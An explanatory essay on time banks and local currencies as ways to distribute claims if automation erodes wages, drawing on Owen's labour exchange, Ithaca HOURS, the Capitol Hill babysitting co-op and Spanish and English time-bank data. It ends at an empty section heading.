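# Time banks and local currencies as ways to distribute claims when human labor loses market value

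## Claims on output and how local currencies create them

Time banks and local currencies are systems of exchange that people run alongside national money. In a time bank, a member who gives an hour of help normally earns one time credit, whatever the service, and can spend it on an hour of help from any other member. A local currency is money for use only within a place or a membership. Some local currencies circulate as paper notes and others as entries on a card or a phone. Such schemes date from the early nineteenth century, and their founders have included socialists, housewives, small businesses and town governments.

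Most adults get what they need by selling their work, which would become harder or impossible if machines did most paid work. Time banks and local currencies are existing attempts to provide other ways of getting what people need, so their history is evidence about how well such alternatives work.

### How an economy divides its output

A claim is anything that lets its holder obtain goods or services from others, such as a wage, a credit, a dividend or a benefit. Workers receive wages from employers. Owners of companies, land and buildings collect profits, interest and rent. Governments tax both groups, pay pensions and benefits, and provide services such as schooling. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid for work rather than for owning capital or land.

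Suppose an economy of 100 people produces 900 baskets of goods a year. Ninety of them work and own nothing, and the other ten own all the machines and land and do no work. With a labor share of 60%, the workers receive 540 baskets, or 6 each, and the owners receive 360, or 36 each. Now suppose that machines take over most of the work, output doubles to 1,800 baskets and the labor share falls to 10%. The workers now receive 180 baskets, or 2 each, a third of what they received before, and the owners receive 1,620, or 162 each.

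There is plenty to go round in this economy. A tax of 360 baskets, about 22% of the owners' income, would bring every worker back to 6 baskets and still leave each owner with 126. Doubling the workers' income along with output, to 12 baskets each, would take 900 baskets, or about 56% of what the owners receive. Wider ownership could do the same job as taxation. If all 100 people had held equal shares in the machines and land from the start, each worker's income would have risen from 9.6 baskets to 18.2. (The arithmetic assumes that output stays the same whatever the tax, which a real government could not count on.)

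Two workers with 6 baskets each may still differ greatly in economic standing, which is a person's secure ability to obtain what they need, together with recognition as someone with a right to it. A worker who gets 4 of those 6 baskets from a tax that the next government might repeal eats as well as before but has weaker standing. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms. It comes either from a good fallback, which is what a person can obtain if they walk away from a bargain, or from being able to withhold something others need. Someone with a job can often threaten to leave for another one or to strike, but someone whose work no employer needs can do neither and will have to find bargaining power elsewhere.

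### Two meanings of lost market value

"Labor loses market value" can mean that employers no longer pay for human work because machines do it more cheaply. It can also mean that people no longer want human work, even from each other. A time bank would have something to trade only if people still wanted each other's work.

Suppose a translator loses all her clients to software. Her neighbors may still want her to mind their children or cook for a sick parent, but they have lost their jobs too and cannot pay her. A time bank can supply the missing means of payment. But if a machine minds the children for next to nothing and the neighbors prefer it, nobody asks for the translator's time, and she would find little to spend a credit on if she had one.

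People will probably keep wanting humans for some services but not others. They might still want a person at a deathbed long after they have stopped wanting one to prepare a tax return. Even if people still want human company, it is unclear whether anyone could make a living by providing it. The translator and her neighbors would still need food, fuel and housing from whoever owns the land and machines. Economists use models of wages under full automation to study how much of these their work could buy.

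By late 2026 neither kind of loss had spread across a whole economy, although American workers' share of income had fallen a long way. The labor share in US nonfarm business fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had been 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. A separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). AI's contribution to the decline is hard to detect. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains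 behind it largely predate the AI boom. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged AI's effects on the labor market small and mixed. The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed peers. Employers had mostly hired fewer of them, and the adjustment appeared in employment rather than base pay. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and the economists call their findings descriptive, not causal. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, likewise traced higher unemployment in exposed occupations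 to longer job searches. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. The evidence on pay also conflicts. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment.

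### Five ways to create a local claim

Researchers have mostly classified local currencies by their purpose or by the order in which the types appeared, according to *A conceptual framework for classifying currencies* (Larue, 2020). Larue prefers to classify them by whether they are legal tender, whether their users control them, and whether they can buy anything or only certain things. For someone with no wage, how a new claim is created matters more, because that largely determines who has to honor it. Backing is whatever obliges or induces someone to accept a claim, such as a reserve, a tax, a contract or members' willingness to work. Redemption means exchanging the claim for a good, a service or national money.

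A time bank credits every hour of work equally. If Rosa spends two hours mending Tom's fence, the organizer adds 2 credits to her account and takes 2 from his, just as if she had spent the two hours drafting his will. No particular person then owes Rosa anything. Tom's debit loosely commits him to helping somebody at some point. The credits are backed only by members' willingness to work, so Rosa can redeem hers only if a member has a skill she wants and agrees to use it.

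Mutual credit keeps the paired entries but lets the two sides agree a price. The buyer goes into debit and the seller into credit, so all balances sum to zero. Suppose Tom, a baker with a balance of zero, agrees to pay Rosa 50 units for the fence. His balance becomes −50 and hers +50. She then buys firewood from Ines for 30 units, which leaves Tom at −50, Rosa at +20 and Ines at +30. Tom's purchase created the 50 units, so nobody had to issue them beforehand, and they disappear once he has sold 50 units' worth of bread to other members. Tom must honor the claim, and a contract or a limit on debits may hold him to it. If he leaves town at −50, Rosa and Ines still have 50 credits between them but can't spend them on his bread, so the loss falls on the remaining members. Mutual credit lets a person without savings buy first and work later, provided the other members expect to want her work.

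People can also buy local money. The issuer of a convertible local currency holds national money in reserve and exchanges the local money back on request, sometimes for a fee or only for businesses. Suppose Rosa gives the issuer 100 euros, which go into the reserve, and receives 100 local notes. She spends them at Tom's bakery, and Tom returns them to the issuer. If the fee is 5%, he gets 95 euros, and the issuer cancels the notes and keeps 5 euros. The issuer is responsible for honoring the notes and can do so from the reserve, while participating shops have agreed to accept them in the meantime. The notes are solidly backed, but this system doesn't help people with no income, because they need national money to buy the notes.

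Some schemes issue tokens to every member without requiring work or savings. For example, a scheme with 1,000 members might credit each of them with 10 tokens a month and debit nobody. If Rosa spends her 10 tokens on bread from Tom, her balance returns to zero and his rises by 10. The scheme adds 10,000 tokens every month, so the supply grows without limit unless something removes them. One remedy is demurrage, a charge that shrinks unspent balances over time and so encourages people to spend. With demurrage of 1% a month, the supply settles at an average balance of 1,000 tokens, where the charge removes 10 tokens per member each month, as many as the scheme issues. Members who hold less than the average receive more than they pay, at the expense of those who hold more, so the scheme works as a small flat income financed by a tax on balances. But no one has promised to honor the tokens. Tom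 accepts them because he expects to spend them, and he may stop as soon as his flour supplier refuses them. Larue notes that Argentina's barter clubs used a related method, in which members received their local money as an interest-free loan.

With public payment, a government creates the claim. A town moves 100 euros from its budget into a reserve, and the bank that runs the scheme credits Rosa's card with 100 local units. She spends them at the bakery, and they move to Tom's account. When Tom redeems them, the bank cancels the units and pays him 100 euros from the reserve. Some towns might let him pay local taxes with the units instead. The town must honor the claim, and can do so as long as it has revenue. Rosa has received an ordinary public transfer that she can spend only in certain places.

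In the economy of 1,800 baskets, the five methods differ in whether they give workers a claim on the owners' output. If the ninety workers form a time bank, they can all benefit from trading work with one another in the evenings, but none of the owners' 1,620 baskets changes hands unless an owner wants something a worker can do and is willing to accept or earn credits to get it. The same is true of mutual credit among the workers and of tokens they issue to themselves. Convertible money redirects the spending of people who already have an income. Only public payment can give workers a claim on the owners' baskets without the owners' consent, and that claim is limited by how much the town can tax the owners. If the machines belong to people living elsewhere, the town may not be able to tax much.

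### Four questions to ask of any scheme

A time bank credit is worth only what other members can supply, so its value depends on who takes part. A time bank of unemployed translators could offer little besides translation. Members' motives matter too, since people with a steady wage may join for company and never test whether the credits could support them. Kobayashi, Miyazaki and Yoshida (2020), in *Historical transition of community currencies in Japan*, could classify 537 Japanese schemes by purpose. Of these, 349 aimed to create connections among people and 258 aimed to revive the regional economy, with some pursuing both. The classification named 12 purposes, and providing members with a living was not among them.

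Saving in a scheme is safe only if the scheme lasts until the savings are spent. Someone who banks an hour of care at fifty to use at eighty needs it to last thirty years. The same survey found 792 schemes in Japan. Launches peaked at 130 in 2002 and were down to between 15 and 20 a year from 2008. About half of the country's schemes stopped within two or three years, according to earlier research that Kobayashi and colleagues cite. Many closed without an announcement, so closing dates are scarce and any estimate of a typical lifespan is rough.

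Local currencies also differ in who sets values. An organizer can value all hours equally, buyers and sellers can negotiate prices, or an issuer can tie the unit to the euro. Each choice attracts some people and deters others. Valuing all hours equally benefits people whose time has a low market price, but it gives dentists a reason to stay away, and members then can't get dental care through the system.

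A scheme's reserve, tax revenue, bookkeeping costs or range of goods may limit its size. In Japan, schemes that used booklets had between dozens and hundreds of participants. Trust also limits size. Thirty neighbors will know if one of them takes help and never gives any, but they cannot supply each other with medicine or electricity. A scheme large enough to offer such things has to extend credit to strangers, some of whom will run up debits and leave.

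## Owen's labour exchange and the Capitol Hill babysitting cooperative

Robert Owen, a cotton manufacturer and socialist, opened the National Equitable Labour Exchange in London on September 17, 1832. Workers exchanged goods they had made for notes denominated in hours of labour, which they could spend on goods other workers had brought. The exchange lasted less than two years, and its members argued over how many hours a coat was worth. In the late 1950s, parents in Washington founded a babysitting cooperative. Its members had no such arguments because they traded only babysitting, but the cooperative struggled with how many hours to issue.

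### How Owen's exchange set its prices

Owen's case for the exchange began with unemployment. His newspaper, *The Crisis*, argued in June 1832 that hundreds of thousands of tradesmen could make more than they needed and wanted each other's surplus, but first had to sell their own to a middleman, at a loss whenever money was short. If an out-of-work tailor needed shoes and an out-of-work shoemaker needed a coat, notes issued against the goods they made would let them trade. But pricing the goods was difficult. Podmore's *Robert Owen* (1924), a biography based largely on Owen's letters and newspapers, reports that two years earlier a London cooperative bazaar had turned down Owen's suggestion of labor notes because its committee could not work out the average value of an hour's labor.

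Owen priced the hour in money, at sixpence, which he took as the average hourly wage, midway between the best-paid and worst-paid work. When a cabinetmaker brought in a chest of drawers, a valuer added the cost of the materials to the cost of the labor at its market rate, then divided the total by sixpence. If the wood cost 10 shillings and the cabinetmaker, who could earn a shilling (12 pence) an hour, spent 20 hours on the job, the total was 30 shillings, or 360 pence. He received notes for 60 hours, of which 40 were for his labor. A laborer on threepence an hour would get notes for only 10 hours for the same 20 hours of work. Owen's notes therefore kept the market's wage differences but expressed them in hours. The exchange also took a commission of a penny in the shilling.

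Depositors soon complained. A tailor wrote to the *Times* that he had spent 36 shillings on cloth and trimmings for a coat, waited three days, and received notes for 32 shillings. Owen replied that the exchange set all its valuations low to compete with the shops, so the tailor's notes would buy as much as before. Podmore points out that the tailor would still have done better to save his labor and bring the exchange the 36 shillings. Another tailor reported getting the full market price for a coat and trousers, both misfits.

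Owen's defense works only if the valuers undervalue everything in the same proportion. Suppose they price a kettle and a fire screen at 10 hours each, or 5 shillings, while the shops charge 7 shillings for the kettle and 3 for the fire screen. Members have deposited 20 of each and hold notes for 400 hours. At sixpence an hour the notes are worth 200 shillings, which is what the whole stock would cost in the shops, so the valuers are right on average. But members with notes take the kettles first, and while the kettles last, a shopkeeper can deposit a 3-shilling fire screen and take a 7-shilling kettle. When the kettles are gone, the remaining notes for 200 hours are nominally worth 100 shillings but can buy only 20 fire screens, which the shops sell for 60. An hour now buys goods worth 3.6 pence instead of 6, and kettle makers have no reason to bring more kettles.

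Shopkeepers did much the same, according to the cooperator George Holyoake in Minor Victorian Writers' *History of Co-operation*. They deposited worthless stock, took the most saleable goods before the public came in, and put up signs welcoming labor notes. Holyoake was a sympathizer writing decades later, and he gives no figures for the damage. Podmore's accounts suggest that it was limited at first, since by late December 1832 members had withdrawn 84% of the goods deposited, measured in hours. Holyoake thought the exchange needed valuers who could judge, as pawnbrokers do, what each item would sell for outside. Such a valuer would have charged 14 hours for the kettle and 6 for the fire screen, which would have made the shopkeepers' trick unprofitable. But an hour would then have meant only sixpence worth of goods at market prices.

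### Why the exchange closed

Depositors blocked the pavement in the opening days, and by December 22 they had brought in goods valued at 445,501 hours, or about £11,100. (The London Museum's *Banknote*, a catalogue entry for one of the notes, repeats a claim that deposits reached 400,000 hours in a single week, which is hard to reconcile with that total.) Most of the depositors were tailors, cabinetmakers and shoemakers. Few people brought food, which limited what the notes could buy, according to the Co-operative Heritage Trust's *The National Equitable Labour Exchange*. The exchange had to buy provisions from merchants who wanted part of the price in cash, and by early 1834 members were paying three-quarters of their grocery bills in ordinary money. Rent was even harder to pay in notes. Charles West, a clerk whom the exchange paid in notes, could buy a coat with them but could not pay his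 landlord, and in December 1832 he wrote to Owen that he owed £5 in rent and would like £5 in cash.

The exchange also lost its building. Its landlord, William Bromley, had let Owen use it rent-free for 1832, then asked for £1,400 a year. Owen thought this too much, and the exchange had to leave in January 1833 at a few days' notice. An audit that July found the stock 9,000 hours (£225) short, which Owen blamed mainly on theft during the move.

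A committee of London trade societies then took over. These societies had been making goods for the exchange to give their unemployed members work, and they elected valuers from their own ranks. The First Carpenters reported 325 days of work by unemployed members between April and June 1833, enough to employ about four people full time. In the committee's first quarter, deposits ran at a little over 10,000 hours a week and the exchange made about £300, two-thirds of it from lectures and festivals. By February and March 1834, deposits had fallen below 2,500 hours a week. The stock also shrank by roughly 14,000 hours more than the recorded exchanges explain, probably because goods were marked down or found missing at a stock-taking in between. In June, Owen's agent reported that the exchange had lost £500 and that the committee's members were quarreling. The exchange closed that year. Owen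 covered a deficit of £2,000, according to the London Museum, or £2,500, according to the International Institute of Social History's *Work Hours on a Voucher*.

Mispriced hours were only one of several causes. The eviction and the theft would have hurt any shop, and magistrates refused to help cooperative trading societies robbed by their own officers, because the societies had no legal standing. Owen's attention was also elsewhere. *Pocket Editions of the New Jerusalem* (Langdon, 2000) records that he called the exchange "a mere pawnbroker's shop" compared with the institutions he hoped to found. The Birmingham branch, which opened in July 1833, also lost its support within about a year, even though it was solvent. It repaid its debts and its shareholders in full and gave the remaining £8 to a hospital.

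### Negotiated prices in Cincinnati and Ithaca

Josiah Warren, an American who had lived in Owen's community at New Harmony, Indiana, tried labor notes before Owen did. His Cincinnati Time Store, which opened in 1827, was their earliest test, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Labour for labour exchange in practice*. Warren sold goods at cost plus a small markup and charged customers for his time, which he measured with a timer. Customers could pay with notes promising their own labor. Twelve pounds of corn counted as an hour, but Warren accepted that hard or disagreeable work should earn more. He never found a rule for how much more and left it to individual judgment. This meant there was no central valuer to offend anyone, but a person's promise of labor is of little use to people who don't know that person or need their work. The store was popular, but Warren closed it in 1830 to found communities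 on the same principle.

Paul Glover launched a paper currency called Ithaca HOURS in Ithaca, New York, in 1991. It had even less to do with measured time. Glover fixed one HOUR at $10, roughly the average local hourly wage, and let buyers and sellers agree on their own prices. A lawyer could ask for several HOURS for an hour of advice. Some low-paid workers gained from the peg. A man who sold bread at the farmers' market told Savdie and Cohen-Mitchell (*Local Currencies in Community Development*, 1997) that he used to make $6 an hour and now made one HOUR.

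Because sellers set their own prices, nobody could profit from a valuer's mistake as the London shopkeepers had. But unwanted notes piled up in the shops, as unwanted goods had at the labour exchange. The organizers did not redeem HOURS for dollars, so a business that took in more than it could spend was left with the surplus. One supermarket's suppliers already took in plenty of HOURS at the farmers' market and insisted that the store pay them in dollars. A farmer refused the notes altogether because she needed dollars for her mortgage, fuel and feed grinding. The organizers issued new notes as members joined but had no formal way of withdrawing them. They sometimes bought a shop's surplus notes with dollars, but they had few dollars to spend.

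At the end of 2007 a food cooperative held $33,731 worth of HOURS, about a third of all those in circulation (Krohn and Snyder, 2008, *An Economic Analysis of Contemporary Local Currencies in the United States*). It responded by accepting fewer. The notes fell out of use in the 2010s, after Glover moved away and shoppers switched to cards. They still outlasted most of the 82 local paper currencies that Americans started between 1991 and 2004, only 17 of which were still active in 2004.

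### Marx's objection to labor money

Karl Marx thought labor money would fail however good the valuers were. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) and in the notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*, he argued that a product's value depends on the time an average producer needs to make something people want using ordinary methods, rather than on the hours its maker actually spent. Suppose most hatters take 5 hours to make a hat and a slow one takes 10. If the exchange credits the slow hatter with 10 hours, it rewards slowness and buyers leave the hat on the shelf. If it credits 5, someone has to know the average, which changes with every improvement in hatmaking. And if hatters make 1,000 hats for 600 customers, 400 hats are surplus even though each took the average time. In a market, the price of hats would fall and some hatters would give up. An exchange that guarantees 5 hours per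 hat must decide in advance how many hats to accept, and Marx concluded that it would eventually have to direct production as a whole.

A defender of labor money can reply that the exchange should let its selling prices move. Hatters would still earn 5 hours per hat, but the exchange would sell the hats at whatever price sold them all, perhaps 3 hours each, and order fewer because of the gap. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell proposed an arrangement like this for a planned economy in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). But on 1,000 hats the exchange pays out 5,000 hours and takes back 3,000, so other goods must sell for 2,000 hours more than they took to make, or the notes will lose value. Marx expected an early socialist society to issue certificates for hours worked, but only once common ownership had replaced production for the market.

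This objection is easier to answer for time banks, because they trade services rather than stocks of goods. Members earn credit for mowing a lawn only if someone has asked for it, so unwanted work doesn't pile up like the 400 surplus hats. A neighbor who takes twice as long as everyone else will probably not be asked again. Time banks also need no valuer, because an hour of legal advice earns the same credit as an hour of mowing.

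### The babysitting cooperative

The Capitol Hill Babysitting Cooperative paid its members in scrip, with each piece worth half an hour of babysitting, according to the Science History Institute's *Greenbacks, Chits, and Scrip*. Two former members described its recession in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977). About 150 couples belonged. Most wanted to keep some scrip in reserve in case they needed several evenings out close together, but at one point there was too little in circulation for all of them to do so. Couples stayed home to save scrip and looked for chances to babysit. But a couple could babysit only when another went out, so there were few chances to earn scrip, which made everyone even more reluctant to spend it. The parents still liked going out as much as before and were willing to babysit.

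The cooperative first tried a rule requiring couples to go out more often. When that didn't work, it gave members an extra allotment of scrip, and evenings out recovered. It also began giving each new couple 30 hours of scrip and asking for only 20 back when they left, so each couple that joined and later left added 10 hours to the supply. Eventually there was too much scrip, and couples who wanted an evening out couldn't find a sitter.

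Suppose a group has ten families, and each wants to keep 6 hours of scrip in reserve. An evening out costs 3 hours, so a family goes out only when it has at least 9. The group has issued 5 hours to each family, or 50 in all, so nobody goes out and all ten families offer to sit. Families can't fix this by trying to save more, because babysitting only moves scrip from one family to another. If the group gives every family 4 more hours, the total rises to 90 and the average to 9. No matter how the scrip then moves around, at least one family will always have 9 hours or more and be ready to go out.

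Now suppose a family stops offering to sit once it has 15 hours, enough for five evenings. As long as the group's total is below 150 hours, at least one family has fewer than 15 and will sit, so there are still plenty of evenings out with 9 hours of scrip per family. But if the group issues 15 hours to each family, all ten want to go out and none will sit, so there are no evenings out, just as with 5 hours each.

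Falling prices could have ended the shortage without any new scrip. If an evening had cost 1.5 hours of scrip instead of 3, a family would have needed only 4.5 hours to go out and still keep a reserve of two evenings, so the original 5 would have been enough. But the cooperative had promised an hour of sitting for an hour of scrip, and halving the price would have given people who had saved 10 hours a claim on 20 hours of their neighbors' time. Time banks make the same promise, so they have to adjust the number of credits instead. Where prices are free to move, issuing too many credits can cause inflation, as it did in Argentina's barter clubs.

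### How much scrip is too much

The computer scientists Ian Kash, Eric Friedman and Joseph Halpern studied the problem mathematically in *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007). In their model, one member at a time needs a favor, which always costs one credit and benefits the recipient more than it burdens the person doing it. Members care less about the future than the present, and each decides when to volunteer. Kash and colleagues prove that if the group is large and its members are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which members volunteer whenever they hold fewer than a certain number of credits. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

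Adding credits helps at first because fewer members have none when they need a favor. Above a critical number of credits per member, however, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody volunteers. A member with a large reserve will not need another credit for a long time, and at some point a favor that far off is not worth the effort of earning it today. This limits the reserve that anyone will work to build. If the average holding reaches that limit, the group can no longer keep enough people volunteering. Credits then buy no help, so even members who have none stop trying to earn them. The best supply is just below the level that causes this collapse, so aiming for it is risky.

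The model's outcome depends on the number of credits per member, so a growing scheme has to issue more credits to keep that number steady. Hoarders, who go on earning credits long after others would stop, take them out of circulation, and the organizer can make up for this by issuing more. If the hoarders later begin to spend, the extra credits may cause the group to collapse. Members who help for free can have a similar effect, because the others then have less need to earn. The model assumes that members can do the favors other members want, so it doesn't address a shortage of food or housing, and issuing more notes would not have paid Charles West's rent.

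An organizer can't observe how patient members are, and so can't calculate the critical number of credits in advance, but can recognize signs of too few or too many. The scheme needs more credits if members who want help have none, or are afraid to spend the few they have. It may have too many if members with credits can't find a volunteer. Issuing more is easy, but withdrawing them means taking credits from people who earned them by working.

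## Neighbourhood time banks in the United States and Europe

Members of a neighborhood time bank can trade anything they will do for each other, from ironing to plastering. They have more to trade than the parents in the babysitting cooperative, who all wanted and could provide the same service, but somebody has to match each request with a person who can meet it. Organizers have started hundreds of time banks in the United States and Europe since the 1980s. Most have stayed small, and their active members typically trade a few hours a year. There is some evidence that time banks relieve loneliness, but very little that they meet material needs.

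### Edgar Cahn's case for the equal hour

Edgar Cahn, an American civil rights lawyer, began experimenting with time credits in the 1980s, when the government was cutting social spending. Cahn and Gray (2015) describe his aim as linking "untapped social capacity to unmet social needs." For example, old people living alone might need visitors and unemployed people nearby might have time to visit, but nobody had the money to pay for the visits.

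Cahn blamed market prices for undervaluing work such as raising children or being a good neighbor. Burgess (2014), in *Evaluation of the Cambridgeshire Timebanks*, summarizes his argument that markets pay well for what is scarce and badly for what almost anyone can provide. Low pay therefore does not mean that the work is unimportant. In YES! Magazine's *Time Banking*, the founders of the first American experiments argue that such work needs a measure of value other than its market price.

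Cahn also thought that welfare programs wasted people's abilities by treating them only as recipients. *Time Banking in Spain* (Valor and Papaoikonomou, 2016) lists among his principles that everyone has skills to share and that what people do unpaid for their families and neighbors counts as work. He wanted people who used a public service to help provide it, which he called co-production. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, time banks have organized young people in Chicago to tutor each other and introduced refugees to local residents in Portland, Maine.

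The same reasoning applies to an economy in which machines do most paid work. If software makes translation abundant, its price falls for the same reason that childcare is cheap, and translators join the retired, disabled and unemployed people Cahn had in mind. Time credits would give translators some of the recognition that economic standing requires, but would not by themselves secure food or housing.

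Counting all hours equally applies Cahn's principle and spares neighbors from haggling. Another advantage is that the American and British authorities treat exchanges between members as volunteering and don't tax them, according to Valor and Papaoikonomou. One English coordinator told Burgess that people on low incomes liked being able to get help without losing benefits.

### One member's account

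Suppose Nora, a retired woman who doesn't drive, joins a time bank in an English village. The coordinator asks what she needs and what she can offer. Like many older recruits, she says she has nothing to give, but she agrees to do some ironing. Her account opens at zero. When she needs a lift to the hospital, the coordinator finds a driver, Ali, who spends two hours taking her. The coordinator moves 2 credits from Nora's account to his. Nora then does an hour and a half of ironing for each of two other members, which brings her balance from −2 to +1, and she spends that credit on an hour's help with her garden. Ali spends his credits on plastering.

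In other time banks Nora would look through a directory and phone a driver herself, which is quicker. The manager of one busy Spanish time bank told Valor and Papaoikonomou that members could solve a problem in two minutes. But that bank's organizers also kept records and encouraged people to trade. In Spanish banks that left nearly everything to the members, trading dwindled, and in some it stopped.

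Nora could take the lift before she had earned anything because her time bank allowed negative balances. Some time banks limit balances. One in southern Germany requires new members to earn hours first, then allows balances between −5 and 50 hours. Other organizers worry less about debits. In *Beyond Longevity* (Xu, Sellers and colleagues, 2024), the coordinator of the Onion River Exchange in Vermont says he used to avoid going into the red. He came to see a negative balance as "like they've given me a hug," a sign that he had received more help than he had given so far.

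A time bank that lets members go into debt cannot run short of credits the way the babysitting cooperative did, but a shortage of requests is a more common problem. When two religious congregations in Toledo, Ohio, launched a time bank together, many people offered help but few would accept it, because members felt it was wrong to take something they could have paid for. Members of a Catholic Charities time bank in Louisiana thought it selfish to expect anything in return for helping, so they saved their credits instead of spending them. Both time banks soon closed.

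### How much members trade

The Ibero-American Association of Time Banks' *4th World Report of Time Banks* (2024) mapped 1,087 time banks and claimed more than 500,000 users in over 60 countries. National counts are older. Xu and colleagues used the lists of two umbrella organizations and their own research to map more than 480 time banks in the United States as of 2017. Burgess put the number in Britain at about 250 in 2014. Estimates for Spain between 2012 and 2014 ranged from 200 to 328. The association says many time banks did not survive the pandemic, so some of these national figures may now be too high.

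Registered members greatly outnumber active ones. Valor and Papaoikonomou interviewed the managers of 28 Spanish time banks in early 2013 and listed the membership of 27. The median was 105 members, and the range was from 10 to 4,000, with the largest operating online. Most of the managers said that between 40% and 80% of their members had never traded. If the share was 60%, a time bank with 105 members had 42 who had ever traded. Valor and Papaoikonomou also surveyed 270 members, who were probably keener than most because they chose to reply. Respondents reported an average of 2.1 exchanges since joining, although many had joined within the previous two years.

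Carnero, Martínez and Sánchez-Mangas (2024), in *Time Banking and Social Capital Creation*, analyzed the accounts of three Barcelona time banks up to October 2016 rather than relying on volunteers' memories. The 452 people who had traded at least once exchanged 5,910 hours over two to three years. Those active for at least a year gave and received a combined average of 12.5 to 18 hours a year, depending on the bank. A few enthusiasts raised the average, and the median was only 6 to 8 hours. The busiest member gave and received about 175 hours in a year, or less than three and a half hours a week. Carnero and colleagues chose these banks partly because they had enough transactions to analyze, so a typical Spanish time bank was probably less active.

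The English figures are similar. Burgess evaluated four new time banks in Cambridgeshire, one of which closed early. By October 2013 the other three had 141 active individuals and 25 active organizations, which had exchanged 2,366 hours. That is about 14 hours per member over one to two years, counting each hour once.

A full-time worker works about 1,800 hours a year, a hundred times the highest of the Barcelona averages. Most time bank members have other income, so time banks might still grow if more members needed them. The best evidence on this comes from Spain during its economic crisis, when about a quarter of the workforce had no job. The unemployed made up roughly the same share of the members surveyed, 24%. Newspapers described time banks as a refuge for the unemployed, but the managers denied that more of them had been joining. The managers thought a time bank helped people stay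 busy and confident but couldn't meet basic needs. One reported that members gave "the bank does not pay my mortgage" as their excuse for not using it.

The survey was mostly online and may have missed the poorest members, but it suggests that losing a wage does not by itself make people trade much with their neighbors. Unemployed Spaniards had the time and the need to trade, but they still had to pay for food and housing in euros.

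### Scarce skills and poor work

Suppose a lawyer who can charge $200 an hour wants her house cleaned, which costs $15 an hour. An hour of legal advice gets her one hour of cleaning through the time bank, but if she sells that hour to a client, she can buy 13 hours of cleaning. She may join anyway because she likes the idea or the people, but she has good reason to offer dog walking and save her legal work for paying clients.

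The Spanish survey fits this pattern in part. Members requested significantly more computer help, hairdressing and massage than was offered, and offered significantly more care of children, old people and pets than was requested. The surplus of care counts against the idea that people without wages could live by looking after each other, but it may only reflect who had joined. Only 4% of respondents were over 65 and 71% had been to university, so the people most likely to need care were mostly absent.

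If machines took a lawyer's clients, she would give up no fees by accepting the same credit per hour as a cleaner, so the objection that equal credit disadvantages highly paid members would be much weaker. But other members might have little use for her advice, since they could get it from the same machines.

Some organizers deliberately discourage regular trading. A manager in Barcelona told Valor and Papaoikonomou that a member could ask someone to pick up her children from kindergarten one day, but not every day, because that would take work from people who look after children for a living. This restraint makes sense while people still earn their living that way, but it means the low levels of trading partly reflect organizers' choices, not only members' willingness to trade.

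Members judge the quality of each other's work by commercial standards. Emilie Dubois, Juliet Schor and Lindsey Carfagna studied the Time Trade Circle, a time bank in the Boston area with more than a thousand members, for a book edited by Schor and Thompson. Valor and Papaoikonomou cite the study as evidence that members keep their consumer habits and still look for the professional service they would get from a business. Convenience matters as well. A manager in Menorca said her mother had 5 hours of credit and needed some trousers sewn. To use the time bank, her mother would have had to call the office, wait for a match, arrange a meeting and hand over the trousers. The manager expected her to pay a shop 5 or 6 euros instead.

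The equal-hour rule makes poor work harder to deal with. In a market, a beginner who sews slowly and unevenly can charge half the usual price and still find customers. A time bank member can't offer a discount, so others either give her a full hour's credit for each hour of work or avoid her work. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reports that after a dispute over a new member's sewing at the Time Trade Circle, the organizers refunded the hours and she stopped offering to sew. Such disputes are rare there, and refunds are easy because a time bank can create as many hours as it likes, but the group lost a seamstress who might have improved with practice.

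Some American members have proposed rating each other's services. Several coordinators told Xu and colleagues that such habits come from thinking in dollars and that members needed to unlearn them. Without ratings, someone who doesn't know the other members can best find a good provider by asking a coordinator who knows what each member does well.

### The coordinator's job

A coordinator recruits members, checks that they are safe to send into someone's home, matches requests with offers, organizes social events and reminds people that the time bank exists. The reminders matter because members who needed something done often didn't think of the time bank, managers in Spain found. The founder of Kola Nut, a time bank in Chicago, compared a time bank to a garden that withers if nobody tends it.

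Organizing a time bank is hard to pay for in credits. Some Spanish time banks pay their organizers in hours, which, like Charles West's labor notes, can't be used for rent. Valor and Papaoikonomou found that unpaid organizers worked more slowly, grew tired and were likely to resign. Of the 23 American time banks that Xu and colleagues studied, about a quarter had a paid lead coordinator. The unpaid coordinator of the Orange County Time Bank in California had a full-time job and ran the time bank on weekends. Eventually it took up both days of every weekend, and she burned out.

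Relying on funders for a coordinator's salary creates difficulties. Each of the four Cambridgeshire time banks received £12,000 a year, mostly to pay a part-time coordinator. The funders generally wanted the banks to focus on frail older people, whose care costs the public most, but a time bank also needs members who can do jobs such as gardening. Services referred some people who needed professional care, and one coordinator protested that she had no training for looking after people at the end of life.

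The Cambridgeshire time bank that closed, in the town of March, lasted about eight months under two successive coordinators and produced few exchanges. Burgess blamed practical problems and poor communication among the organizations running it. She thought the other three would probably close if they lost their funding, because no member seemed willing to take over. Nearby, however, a volunteer had coordinated the St Neots time bank for around two years, and another had recently started one in St Ives.

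### How time banks decline

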